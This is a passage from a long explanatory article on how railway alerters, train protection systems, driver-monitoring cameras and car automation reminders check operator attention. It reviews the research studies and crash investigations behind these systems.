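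Queensland Rail had already tried to make drivers more likely to act on warnings. On this train it had made the alarm for restrictive signals louder and the beeps for clear ones quieter. It also required drivers to respond to each restrictive warning by saying aloud what the signal showed, where the next one was and what they intended to do. This was a sensible requirement, because it is difficult to name the next signal without thinking about it. But the railway's own investigation found that the driver had not done this on the approach to the red signal. The driver remembered doing it earlier that morning but not whether it had happened at Fortitude Valley. The same lapse that lets a driver acknowledge a warning without thinking about the signal can also make the driver forget the commentary.

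The louder alarm did not distinguish a red signal from the 20 before it. The ATSB criticised the absence of a higher-priority alert for a red signal. Such an alert might help drivers who mistake a red for a yellow, as the Ladbroke Grove driver may have done, if it sounds early enough for them to stop. *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021) goes further and recommends that automatic braking depend on whether the situation is unsafe, not on whether the driver has failed to acknowledge a warning. Britain has supplemented AWS with equipment that can brake a train even after the driver has cancelled the horn.

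### The American pilot study

The one experiment designed to detect habituation in locomotive cabs did not detect it. Ozdemir and colleagues ran it for the Federal Railroad Administration between 2019 and 2022. Nine experienced drivers each spent four to six hours in a simulator, running a freight train over the same 300-mile route. The researchers treated the first driver's session as a trial run and analysed the other eight.

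The researchers expected drivers to respond more and more slowly to the ordinary alerter as it kept going off. To check whether any slowing came from habituation or fatigue, they occasionally played an unfamiliar tone, which drivers had to acknowledge with a button not normally used in the simulator. Such a tone can restore a response weakened by habituation but not one weakened by fatigue, so drivers who had habituated should have responded faster to the first alert after a tone than to the last one before it.

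Drivers instead took slightly longer to respond after a tone, averaging 3.52 seconds at the last alerter before it and 3.75 seconds at the first one after it. The difference was not statistically significant. They acknowledged every alerter in time, so the simulator never applied the penalty brakes.

The drivers responded to 108 of the 157 unfamiliar tones, but more than half of those tones were unintentional. The experimenter's laptop sounded a reminder to play the part of the dispatcher, and the drivers could hear it over the radio. Some began acknowledging it, so the researchers counted it as another unfamiliar tone.

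| Tone | Times played | Responses within 15 seconds | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tones | 68 | 59 | 87% |
| Laptop reminders | 89 | 49 | 55% |
| Total | 157 | 108 | 69% |

The total is a poor measure of the drivers' alertness because nobody had planned for them to answer the laptop. The reminders also spoiled the main test, because each driver heard an unfamiliar sound about once every 12 to 18 minutes, which left little time for a response to weaken between sounds. Several drivers said that the strange route and cab had made them more attentive than usual, and the researchers recommended repeating the work on real locomotives.

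Another problem is that this study of responses to repeated sounds may have measured mostly how quickly drivers noticed a display. The alerter began with a silent five-second countdown on the screen, and then the alarm sounded. The researchers measured response times from the start of the alerter, and the average was 3.66 seconds. If the timing started with the countdown, drivers usually pressed the button before the alarm sounded.

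The drivers also averaged about 17 years' experience. Their response to a familiar alarm could have weakened long before they entered the simulator, and a few hours there would not have revealed it.

Even a flawless version of this experiment would have missed the problem AWS presents, because the researchers were looking for slower or missing responses, and automatic responses stay fast and reliable. The British driver who pressed the button in half a second would have passed easily, and so would the Brisbane driver. To detect automatic responding, an experiment would have to include some alerts that require more than a press, or stop the simulator just after an acknowledgement and ask the driver what the warning was about.

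One result from the pilot does bear on this, although the researchers made little of it. Besides the 108 responses to unfamiliar tones, the eight drivers wrongly pressed the special button 66 times after other sounds, with between 1 and 16 wrong presses per driver. A few were due to the researchers' own mistakes, such as an error sound from a computer. The researchers suggest that the drivers were used to different sounds in their own cabs, and someone who is unsure whether a beep is part of the test may well press to be safe. But the drivers made more of these wrong presses than correct responses to the planned tones.

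## Harder checks, cameras and automatic braking on railways

After the collisions at Thompsontown and Sugar Valley, the NTSB called for alerters that require some thought. A driver may be able to press a button while half asleep, so the device should require something a half-asleep driver can't do. Other remedies monitor the driver's eyes instead of responses, or brake the train automatically even if the driver has acknowledged a warning.

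### Making the response harder

The simplest change is to make the prompts unpredictable. A driver using Sifa can learn to release the pedal every 15 seconds without waiting for the lamp. If prompts come at random moments and the device ignores any response made before a prompt, the driver has to notice the lamp or the horn. Random timing alone is not enough. If an early release still restarts the timer, and the shortest interval is longer than 15 seconds, the same driver will never get a prompt.

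Unpredictable prompts can also interrupt a driver who is braking for a difficult station approach. With a regular timer, the driver can reset the device just before the approach and then concentrate on braking. Random timing also doesn't stop drivers from answering the alarm itself by reflex, as the NTSB thought the Thompsontown driver had done.

A device can also vary the required response, for instance by requiring the left button for a green light and the right button for an amber one, so that the driver has to look at the light. Someone who presses either button without looking has a 50% chance of passing one check but only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. A wrong press has to count as a failure, because otherwise the driver can pass every check by pressing both buttons in turn. But if a wrong press brakes the train, even an alert driver will sometimes stop it by mistake.

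In *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers*, Dattel, Popkin and Pollard (2002) compared a conventional alerter with one that required a simple mental task. Four university students each did a series of vigilance tasks in two sessions of four or eight hours, one by day and one by night. The researchers measured the proportion of time the students' eyes were closed and how quickly they reacted.

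With the mental task, the students' eyes were closed less at night and their reactions were faster by day than with the conventional alerter. This is encouraging but very thin evidence. Each student used one alerter by day and the other by night, so the night-time comparison was between different people, probably two in each group. People differ greatly in how sleepy they get at three in the morning, and one unusually sleepy student could have produced the night-time result. The benefit also appeared in a different measure at night than by day. The experiment was the first of three phases, and its participants were not drivers.

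In the Thompsontown collision, the driver's radio replies apparently stopped before his pedal presses did, which is better evidence that a more demanding response fails sooner. The replies were also part of his job. A task invented for the alerter, such as a sum on a screen, would not show that a driver had read the last signal.

A harder check would also take the driver's eyes off the track. At 160 km/h, a driver who spends three seconds on a task travels about 130 metres. A task that comes once a minute takes up 5% of the driver's time, and will sometimes come just as a signal appears. Dattel and colleagues discuss their results in terms of adaptive automation, in which a system adjusts a person's workload to their condition. An adaptive alerter could set tasks only on dull stretches, but it would need a reliable way to tell them from busy ones.

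### Nuisance and tampering

A harder check is more annoying, and drivers tend to defeat devices that annoy them. In the late 1980s, an American manufacturer developed an alerter meant to interrupt drivers as little as possible. Using the throttle, brakes, horn, bell or sander reset it. A new foot pedal left the driver's hands free. It rang the bell when pressed lightly, sounded the horn when pressed further and applied the emergency brake when pressed all the way. *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990) describes tests of the system in a locomotive simulator. A description of the equipment in the report states that the nuisance of earlier devices would "inevitably" lead crews to get round or disable them. The simulator's previous alerter reset whenever the driver touched it, and an electrical connection to the driver's seat could defeat it.

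Sixteen drivers each completed up to four runs, half of them with the new equipment. The simulator scored their braking, throttle use, control of forces in the train and signalling at road crossings. The average score was 79.8% with the equipment and 80.5% without it, so there was no sign that it improved their driving.

However, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Rested drivers averaged 80.2% and tired ones 80.1%, which suggests the score was insensitive to fatigue. The tired drivers may also not have been very tired. The researchers had meant to test them straight after a shift, but the drivers believed this would break the legal limits on working hours, so "without rest" came to mean after at least four hours at work or in a simulator. The route also had 103 road crossings in about 64 miles, or roughly one a minute. Drivers had to sound the horn at each crossing, which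 reset the alerter.

The alerter sounded more often when drivers were tired, but they always responded before it applied the brakes. This is consistent with the alerter working as a reminder, but does not show what happens when a driver is close to sleep.

### Sounding the alarm less often

*Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, an MIT thesis by Aboukhalil (2006), also treated needless alarms as the main problem. Two passenger train drivers counted 41 alerts in 75 minutes between Boston and Worcester, Massachusetts. Aboukhalil reports that drivers could hold down some reset switches by hanging a set of keys on them. He also repeats an anecdote that some drivers make button-pushing movements while asleep at home.

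His solution was to combine an ordinary alerter with an infrared camera that measured the percentage of time the driver's eyes were closed (PERCLOS). An alarm would sound only if the driver had not touched the controls for a while and the camera also detected drowsiness. He tested this in a computer simulation of eight-hour night freight trips. The results below are for a camera that gave its first alert when the eyes had been closed for 30% of the previous minute.

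| Equipment | Needless alerts per hour | Average delay before alerting a sleeping driver | Chance that an alert is on at a given moment of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerter alone | 42 | 29 seconds | 61% |
| Camera alone | 143 | 12 seconds | 80% |
| Both must agree | 2 | 31 seconds | 58% |

Requiring both devices to agree removed about 95% of the alerter's needless alerts and added only two seconds to the delay. The camera performed poorly on its own because it treated looking away as closed eyes. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold, the simulated camera gave about 3,000 needless alerts an hour. On 13 real trips, Aboukhalil had found that drivers turned their heads too far for their eyes to be visible about 6% of the time and spent another 2% elsewhere in the cab.

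The simulation assumed that a sleeping driver never touched the controls, which removes the problem Aboukhalil set out to solve. If a driver presses the button by reflex while half asleep, the alerter stays quiet, and since both devices must agree, this also suppresses the camera's warning. The combined system would then be worse than the camera alone. It could still help indirectly if rarer alarms kept drivers from developing the reflex. Aboukhalil hoped for this, but the simulation did not test it, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how rare the alarms would have to be.

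He also found that the simulated results improved when either device could raise the alarm by itself below 25 mph, where the alerter's interval is long. The average delay fell to 25 seconds, but needless alerts rose from two an hour to about six. The camera he had tested worked only in the dark, so for daytime trips he had to assume a camera that did not yet exist.

### A camera and a pair of glasses

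Twenty years later, cameras work in daylight and are common in cars. Between 2022 and 2024, Dunn and colleagues tested whether they would work in a locomotive. Nine passenger train drivers drove a full-size simulator in front of one fixed infrared camera, and five of them also wore eye-tracking glasses. The route was meant to be dull. It took about two hours each way at up to 80 mph, in simulated darkness with no station stops.

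The camera reliably located most drivers' heads about 95% of the time, and it usually tracked the eyelids well for the four drivers without glasses. But it tracked every driver's pupils poorly for more than half of the session, and it needed the pupils to work out where a driver was looking. It was therefore better suited to detecting closed eyes than eyes looking in the wrong direction. It recorded 98 spells of inattention longer than five seconds for one driver and none for another, but the researchers could not tell how many were real.

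Even head tracking sometimes failed for minutes at a time. The longest gap was 267 seconds, in which a train at 80 mph covers almost six miles. Unlike car drivers, the participants leaned back, stood up and moved about. The researchers point out that train drivers are more likely to do this when they get tired, because it helps them stay awake. A single camera is therefore most likely to lose sight of drivers when they are tired and most need monitoring.

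These gaps make it difficult to connect a camera to the brakes. A missing face may mean that the driver has stood up, left the cab or collapsed out of view, and the camera tested could not distinguish between these. Braking whenever the face disappears would often stop the train when the driver is only stretching their legs, but not braking could leave the train running with nobody in control. A dead man's pedal avoids this problem because a driver can keep a foot on it throughout, but cannot keep still in front of a camera for hours.

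The glasses moved with the driver but also slipped. They lost track of both of one driver's pupils for almost five minutes. For another driver, they recorded an eye closure of more than three minutes, which the video showed was false. The two systems also gave different results for the same drivers. For one driver, the camera counted 15 eye closures of more than five seconds and the glasses counted 25, even though the glasses had no usable data for half of the trip.

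Some of the problems may have arisen because the infrared lights on the glasses interfered with the camera. The study also had no independent measure of sleepiness, such as a recording of brain activity, so it can't show how many real lapses either system missed. There is still good evidence for its conclusion that neither system's data were adequate for assessing a driver from minute to minute. The systems had these gaps even in a simulator, without the vibration and changing sunlight of a real cab.

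Using several cameras would probably solve much of the tracking problem but would cost more. The model tested can work in a set of up to eight. The drivers liked the camera, which required nothing of them, and disliked the glasses, which had to be tight to stay in place. Dunn and colleagues still expect privacy objections to cameras, because drivers may fear that managers will punish them for what a recording shows. They mention radar as an alternative, which can detect breathing and heartbeat through clothing without recording an image, but they did not test it.

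### Truck drivers with a drowsiness gauge

Even an accurate monitor is of little use unless the driver acts on its warnings. In *Biobehavioral Responses to Drowsy Driving Alarms and Alerting Stimuli*, Mallis, Maislin and colleagues (2000) investigated this with 16 professional truck drivers. Each driver completed two sessions of several hours in a truck simulator, each after a normal night's work. A camera measured eye closure in both sessions, but the drivers received warnings in only one. The warnings began with a gauge that changed from green to amber to red. If the drowsiness continued or got worse, a tone sounded, followed by either a recorded voice or a buzzer with a peppermint scent.

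The warnings seemed to help most on the second half of the drive, when the drivers were sleepier. With warnings, they reached the alarm thresholds less often and drifted out of their lane less often. The lane result is more useful because it doesn't depend on the camera that produced the warnings. Both results were barely statistically significant, and several others were not significant.

The data in the report's appendix do not support the abstract's claim that drivers anticipated the alarm "from moment to moment" and roused themselves until the gauge went down. Such a pattern would resemble the rhythm that drivers develop with Sifa. The researchers logged movements such as stretching, rubbing the face and shifting in the seat, and found that these did not cluster in the minutes when the gauge was amber or red. In the second half of the drive, one driver made 18 such movements in those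 minutes, compared with about 23 expected at his normal rate.

Instead, the drivers moved about more throughout. In the second half of the drive, while the gauge was green, they made a median of 0.67 movements a minute with warnings and 0.51 without. Some drivers said the warnings had made them concentrate harder. Knowing that the monitor was there may have been enough to make them move more, and if so, the effect could fade as drivers get used to the equipment. Each driver used it for only one night.

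The benefit was also brief. In a ten-minute reaction test after the drive, the drivers had about as many lapses with the warnings as without them. No driver stopped to rest, whatever the gauge showed. The experiment gave them little reason to, since it didn't allow naps or caffeine and paid them to finish on time. But many train drivers are in a similar position, because they have a timetable and can't pull over to nap. Even if a warning makes them aware that they are drowsy, they have to keep going unless the railway can relieve them.

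### The trams in Croydon

In 2016, a tram derailed at Sandilands in Croydon, south London, after entering a sharp curve at about 73 km/h, where the limit was 20 km/h. Investigators concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness, possibly in a microsleep. The tram had a dead man's control, which did not stop it.

In 2017 the operator fitted its trams with a monitor that tracks the driver's eyes with an infrared camera. If the eyes close for too long or the driver looks away, the monitor sounds an alarm and shakes the seat. Some drivers objected, partly on grounds of privacy. They had some reason to, because a vigilance pedal, though tiresome, reveals much less about the driver than a camera, which can also record yawns and glances out of the side window. The employer decides what happens to the recording.

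Tram drivers sit facing forward in a small cab, so a single camera probably suits them better than it suits locomotive drivers. It is harder to warn the driver in time. A tram that slows at 1.3 metres per second squared, a fairly firm rate, needs about 13 seconds and 180 metres to slow from 80 to 20 km/h. If a driver falls asleep shortly before a curve like the one at Sandilands, the camera must detect the closed eyes, and the driver must wake up, understand where the tram is and start braking about 180 metres before the curve. The alarm is more likely to help a driver who nods off on a long straight, or to prompt one who is getting drowsy to report it.

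The Croydon network later installed equipment that automatically brakes a tram if it is going too fast at certain high-risk places. This works whether the driver is asleep, distracted or mistaken about where the tram is.

### Braking whatever the driver acknowledges

Automatic train protection is equipment that enforces signals or speed limits. Britain's version, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), works alongside AWS. By the end of 2003, British railways had fitted TPWS to their trains and to most signals that protect junctions.

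TPWS uses pairs of radio transmitters between the rails. One pair lies at the signal itself and is active when the signal is red. A train that passes over it brakes at once, even if the driver has just cancelled the AWS horn. This would often be too late for a fast train, so another pair lies further back to measure the train's speed. The first transmitter starts a timer on the train, which runs for about one second on a passenger train. If the train reaches the second transmitter before the time is up, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. The distance between the two transmitters therefore sets the permitted speed:

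permitted speed = distance between transmitters ÷ timer setting

If the transmitters are 20 metres apart and the timer is set to one second, any train going faster than 20 metres per second (72 km/h) will brake automatically. A driver who is slowing down properly will not notice the check.

TPWS is designed to stop a train before it reaches anything it could hit, though not always before the signal. British main-line signals normally have a safety margin of about 180 metres beyond them, and a train that stops within it has still passed a signal at danger (a SPAD) but has probably hit nothing. Counting SPADs therefore understates what TPWS achieves. Using a model of risk rather than a count of accidents, the British rail industry estimated that the risk from SPADs fell by about 90% in the decade or so after 2001. TPWS was probably the main reason, but the industry also improved driver training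 and signal placement in those years.

Some gaps remain because TPWS checks speed only where there are transmitters, and the rules did not require them at every signal whose only purpose is to keep trains on the same line apart. The moving trains at Loversall Carr and near Bedford had both passed a red signal, so British equipment still does not stop in time every train that passes one. Braking also depends on grip. At Salisbury in 2021, a train that was already braking slid past a red signal on slippery rails and hit another train.

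People can also switch the protection off. In March 2015, the driver of a steam-hauled excursion train near Wootton Bassett failed to acknowledge an AWS warning in time, and the brakes began to come on. To keep the train moving, the crew used a valve to cut out the automatic braking, which also disabled TPWS. The train then passed a red signal and stopped across a junction that an express had gone through less than a minute earlier. As with the flag sticks in Sydney, the crew removed a protection to deal with an immediate nuisance.

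### Positive train control

The American system, positive train control (PTC), supervises the train continuously. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, usually by satellite, and receives the state of signals and switches by radio. It uses this information, the speed limits, and the train's weight and length to work out where the train must start braking to stop or slow down in time. It warns the driver as the train approaches this point. The driver can't prevent the computer from braking just by pressing a button, and has to slow the train.

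This is the main difference from an alerter. At Hoxie, the driver's last chance to stop depended on his being awake to hear an alarm. PTC would have calculated that the train could not continue at 45 mph towards a red signal and braked whether or not anybody in the cab responded.

Congress required positive train control (PTC) in 2008, soon after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages, so he was awake and able to operate an alerter. Railroads finished installing PTC on about 57,500 miles of track at the end of 2020. The National Transportation Safety Board believes PTC would have prevented more than 150 accidents since 1969, in which about 300 people died.

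That figure shows how large the problem was, but not what PTC has achieved. Collisions of this kind were already rare, perhaps a few a year, so measuring the change reliably will take many years of records. There is still strong reason to expect a benefit, because in most of the accidents described so far, a train passed a stop signal that a working PTC system would have enforced.

PTC has weaknesses at low speed and in places that the law exempts. American rules sometimes allow a train to enter a stretch of line that another train already occupies, provided it goes slowly enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see. PTC can enforce the upper speed limit, typically 20 mph, but it generally has no data on exactly where the train ahead ends. The 12 km/h collision of the iron ore trains near Port Hedland was of this kind. The law exempts many terminal tracks. At Hoboken, New Jersey,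 in 2016, a commuter train hit the end of the track at about 21 mph, killing a woman on the platform. The driver had undiagnosed sleep apnoea.

In these places the driver's attention is still the main protection, and railroads rely on alerters to check it. PTC does not replace alerters on the open line either. If a driver dies on a long stretch of clear track, the train is not breaking any limit, so PTC may let it continue for many miles until it reaches a stop signal or a lower speed limit. Nobody would be there to notice a car on a crossing or a fire in the train.

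### When the train drives itself

Automatic train operation makes alerters harder to design because it removes the driving tasks that reset them. On London's Victoria line, which has used it since 1968, the driver closes the doors and presses two buttons, and the train then accelerates, keeps to the speed limits and stops at the next station by itself.

On an underground line, the driver has to press the start buttons at each station, so if the driver collapses at a platform, the train stays there. When stations are two minutes apart, this check works about as well as a slow vigilance timer and costs nothing. Main-line trains that run for half an hour without stopping don't have this check, and nor do long freight trains. North American railroads already use software that controls the throttle and dynamic brake for long stretches to save fuel.

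When software controls the throttle, the driver loses the most common way of resetting the alerter through ordinary work. Counting the software's throttle changes as resets would repeat the fault at Hoxie. If only the driver's own movements count, as the American rule requires, the driver has little left to do except sound the horn and press the reset button. At 60 mph on a stretch with no crossings, the driver would get 45 prompts in half an hour, with hardly any other physical activity in between.

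This is close to the job that Bosch and colleagues gave their drivers in the simulator. Dunn and colleagues note that cars have the same problem. Some cars detect drowsiness from uneven steering, but they can't when they steer themselves. The researchers suggest that locomotives could combine several sources of data about the driver, which would be more reliable than using any one alone. However, automatic operation removes most of the data that comes from driving, leaving mainly the reset button and the cameras.

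## Attention reminders in partly automated cars

A partly automated car controls its speed and steers to stay in its lane. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, and Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist are examples. Signals and automatic protection keep a self-driving train away from other trains, but the car has only its own sensors. It can fail to detect a stopped truck or misread the lane markings, and then the driver has to prevent the crash. The driver's main job is therefore to watch the road while the car does most of the driving.

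Steering an ordinary car is a kind of check on the driver's attention. A driver who looks at a phone for several seconds tends to drift out of the lane, notice and look up. When the car steers itself, looking away has no immediate consequence, so manufacturers have to add a separate check. Car drivers also have less time to react than train drivers. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, and a hazard may come into view only a few seconds ahead. A driver can respond to a prompt every half minute and still easily miss the hazard.

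### From a silent icon to a lockout

Some partly automated cars check the driver's attention by measuring the turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel. Others detect the touch of a hand, or use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the car doesn't detect the expected sign of attention, it gives a reminder, which becomes more insistent until the driver responds. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the reminders in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on torque alone at the time.

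| Stage | On the central screen | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly | none | carries on |
| 2 | small red hands and faster flashing | one short tone | carries on |
| 3 | as in stage 2 | two short tones | carries on |
| 4 | large red hands | continuous tone | slows down and refuses to steer for the rest of the drive |

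Stage 1 lasted up to about 15 seconds and stage 2 up to about 10, but the car sometimes skipped stages. Before stage 4, the driver could end the reminder without looking at the road, by nudging the steering wheel, turning a scroll wheel on it or pressing a stalk.

Torque is also a poor measure of whether someone is holding the wheel. A hand resting still may not apply enough force, but a knee or a weight hung on the rim can. The weight is much like the flag sticks that held down the pedals in Sydney's trains.

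### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent a Model 3 to each of 14 people for a month. None had used partial automation before, and all had about an hour and a half of training. Cameras in the cars recorded the drivers' hands and faces.

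The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. About 98% of the reminders ended at the silent first stage, after three seconds on average and usually because the driver nudged the wheel. The other 72 went on to later stages, and 16 of these ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts and three others for the rest. Three of these four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, in two cases two seconds after a lockout.

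| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at stage 1, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

About half of the month's reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, as Tesla required, so they were in effect false alarms. Their share fell sharply over the month, so drivers' behavior changed more than the modest rise in stage 1 reminders suggests. Applying the percentages in the table to the weekly totals gives roughly 170 reminders with both hands off the wheel in the first week and 630 in the fourth, nearly four times as many. These are estimates because the researchers could not make out the drivers' hands in almost a fifth of the recordings.

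The false alarms may have contributed to this, because a driver who gets a reminder while already holding the wheel has less reason to keep holding it.

### Less attentive, or better at timing?

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned against training people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". The study supports part of this warning. Over time, fewer reminders escalated, and drivers took the same time to put a hand back on the wheel. If they had only become less attentive, they would probably have responded more slowly and let more reminders escalate. The main change was that drivers who let go again after a reminder did so about a second sooner by the fourth week than in the first.

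This suggests that they had learned how the reminders worked and how much they could get away with. German train drivers usually release the Sifa pedal before the lamp lights up, but the Tesla drivers often waited for the reminder. Its first stage is silent and has no penalty, so they had little reason to act sooner.

Drivers can learn the timing of reminders and also become less attentive, but the evidence on attention is mixed. Around stage 1 reminders, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time on activities unrelated to driving in the fourth week than in the first, and 9 points more looking down or over their shoulders. But they spent 8 points less looking at the central screen, so the time they spent looking at the road can't have changed much. The researchers counted looking at the screen as related to driving because they could not tell whether a driver was checking the speed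 or choosing music.

The study also covers only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it can't show whether the drivers became less attentive over whole trips. It also didn't include drivers who received no reminders, who might have relaxed even more.

The reminders themselves sometimes distracted drivers. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a stage 1 reminder but only 56% of the time during it, because they looked at the screen instead.

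### Distracted with both hands on the wheel

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) compared partial automation with ordinary driving. They lent Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks and measured how often, on highways, the drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or used the car's controls. Pilot Assist, the car's partial automation system, also used steering torque to check for hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version.

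| Group | No assistance, weeks 1–2 | No assistance, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original software | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B, after the first update | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C, after both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, and later more distracted. Growing complacency would produce this pattern, but the later figures come from very little driving. In weeks 3 and 4, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour and group B for 0.6 hours. Group B's drivers were distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes, and a couple of drivers eating at the wheel could account for most of it.

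Group C used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, so its results are more reliable. These drivers were distracted about a third of the time with it and roughly half as often without it, although the difference was no longer statistically significant in the second half. They had the strongest reminders, which changed colour and ended in pulsing tones. But they drove more on highways than the other groups, and their training emphasised the system's benefits more, so comparing the groups doesn't show whether the stronger reminders helped.

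The drivers in all three groups also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. A driver may switch it on because they want to eat a sandwich, in which case the car didn't cause the distraction, though it may have made eating while driving seem safer.

Group B shows that a driver can comply with a hands-on-wheel rule while distracted. These drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist, even in the weeks when they were distracted for a quarter of the time.

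### Twenty-five seconds in 37 minutes

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died when the Tesla Model S he was driving on Autopilot hit the trailer of a truck near Williston, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) is the official report on the crash. According to Fortune (2017), the investigators found that the car required Brown to have his hands on the wheel for 37 minutes of the trip but detected them for only 25 seconds.

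The car gave seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. After each chime, it detected his hands for one to three seconds. The contact may have lasted longer, since the sensor could miss a hand resting still, but a touch of a second or two was enough to end the warning.

About two minutes before the crash, Brown raised the cruise control speed. This reset the timer for the next warning, even though he did not need to hold the wheel to do it. Unlike the automatic horn at Hoxie, this reset came from the driver, so he was presumably awake and able to move, but he may not have been watching the road.

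In September 2016, Tesla announced changes that included a temporary lockout for drivers who ignored audible warnings. Its chief executive said the changes would probably have prevented Brown's death. As Fortune describes it, the lockout might not have affected Brown, because he had responded to every audible warning.

A later crash suggests that a driver can touch the wheel often without paying attention. On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and into a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. ISHN reports that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, but not in the last six. Its only reminders had come more than 15 minutes earlier. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him, and called steering torque "an ineffective surrogate measure of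 driver engagement".

### The recall of December 2023

In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation that led to the recall, after a series of Teslas had hit emergency vehicles stopped on highways. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 such crashes. In those with video, the drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact.

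In all 11 crashes with detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the impact, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the cars gave no reminder until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on. So most of these drivers had apparently passed the check and still failed to respond to a hazard in plain view. We can't tell from these crashes how common this is, because the sample leaves out drivers who saw a fire engine and braked in time.

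NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them, for example because there was too little data or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or at least hit less hard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyses the timing of 109 of these collisions that had suitable data. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19.

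In another 111 crashes, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. Autopilot resisted manual steering, and the automatic steering shut off if the driver overcame that resistance. Drivers were supposed to respond to reminders by turning the wheel slightly, but turning it too hard could leave nobody steering. NHTSA does not report how many of these drivers were responding to a reminder. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering on their own.

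NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers with a system that allowed them to do too much. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, stating that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes, which Tesla made through a software update:

- larger warnings, higher up on the screen in two of the models
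- stricter checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- an optional setting that switches off the cruise control too if the driver overrides the steering

By early May 2024, NHTSA had found 20 crashes of the same types in cars that already had the update. The update had not prevented all such crashes, but the count alone could not show whether it had made them rarer. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla how far cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the update.

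In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began. A driver could therefore avoid at least that part of any improvement by taping over the camera. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the monitoring that follows activation, but NHTSA did not say whether this made it stricter or more lenient.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the update worked. Tesla had updated almost 99% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so installation is no longer the main uncertainty.

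### Cameras and the rules in 2026

Cameras have since taken over much of the checking. In 2024, Tesla stopped requiring regular nudges of the steering wheel in its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as long as the camera detected that the driver was watching the road. The new check is arguably stricter, because a nudge proved little and the camera monitors something closer to attention. But drivers who no longer need to touch the wheel may take longer to grab it in an emergency.

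A driver-facing camera suits a car better than a locomotive cab, where drivers stand up and move about, but sunglasses can still hide the eyes. The camera also can't detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it.

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has needed a system that warns drowsy drivers, and since July 2026, one that warns distracted drivers. At 50 km/h or more, a car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars that control both speed and steering to monitor the driver's eyes as well as hands, and to escalate the warnings if the driver does not respond.

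The United States has relied more on investigations and recalls. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a standard for driver monitoring systems and require them in all new cars with Level 2 automation. NHTSA has meanwhile been investigating warnings about the automation's limits. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) deals with whether Full Self-Driving detects poor visibility and warns the driver. In March 2026, the agency moved this investigation to a more advanced stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Such warnings matter most to drivers who have come to rely on the car's alerts to know when to look up.

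### The manufacturers' case

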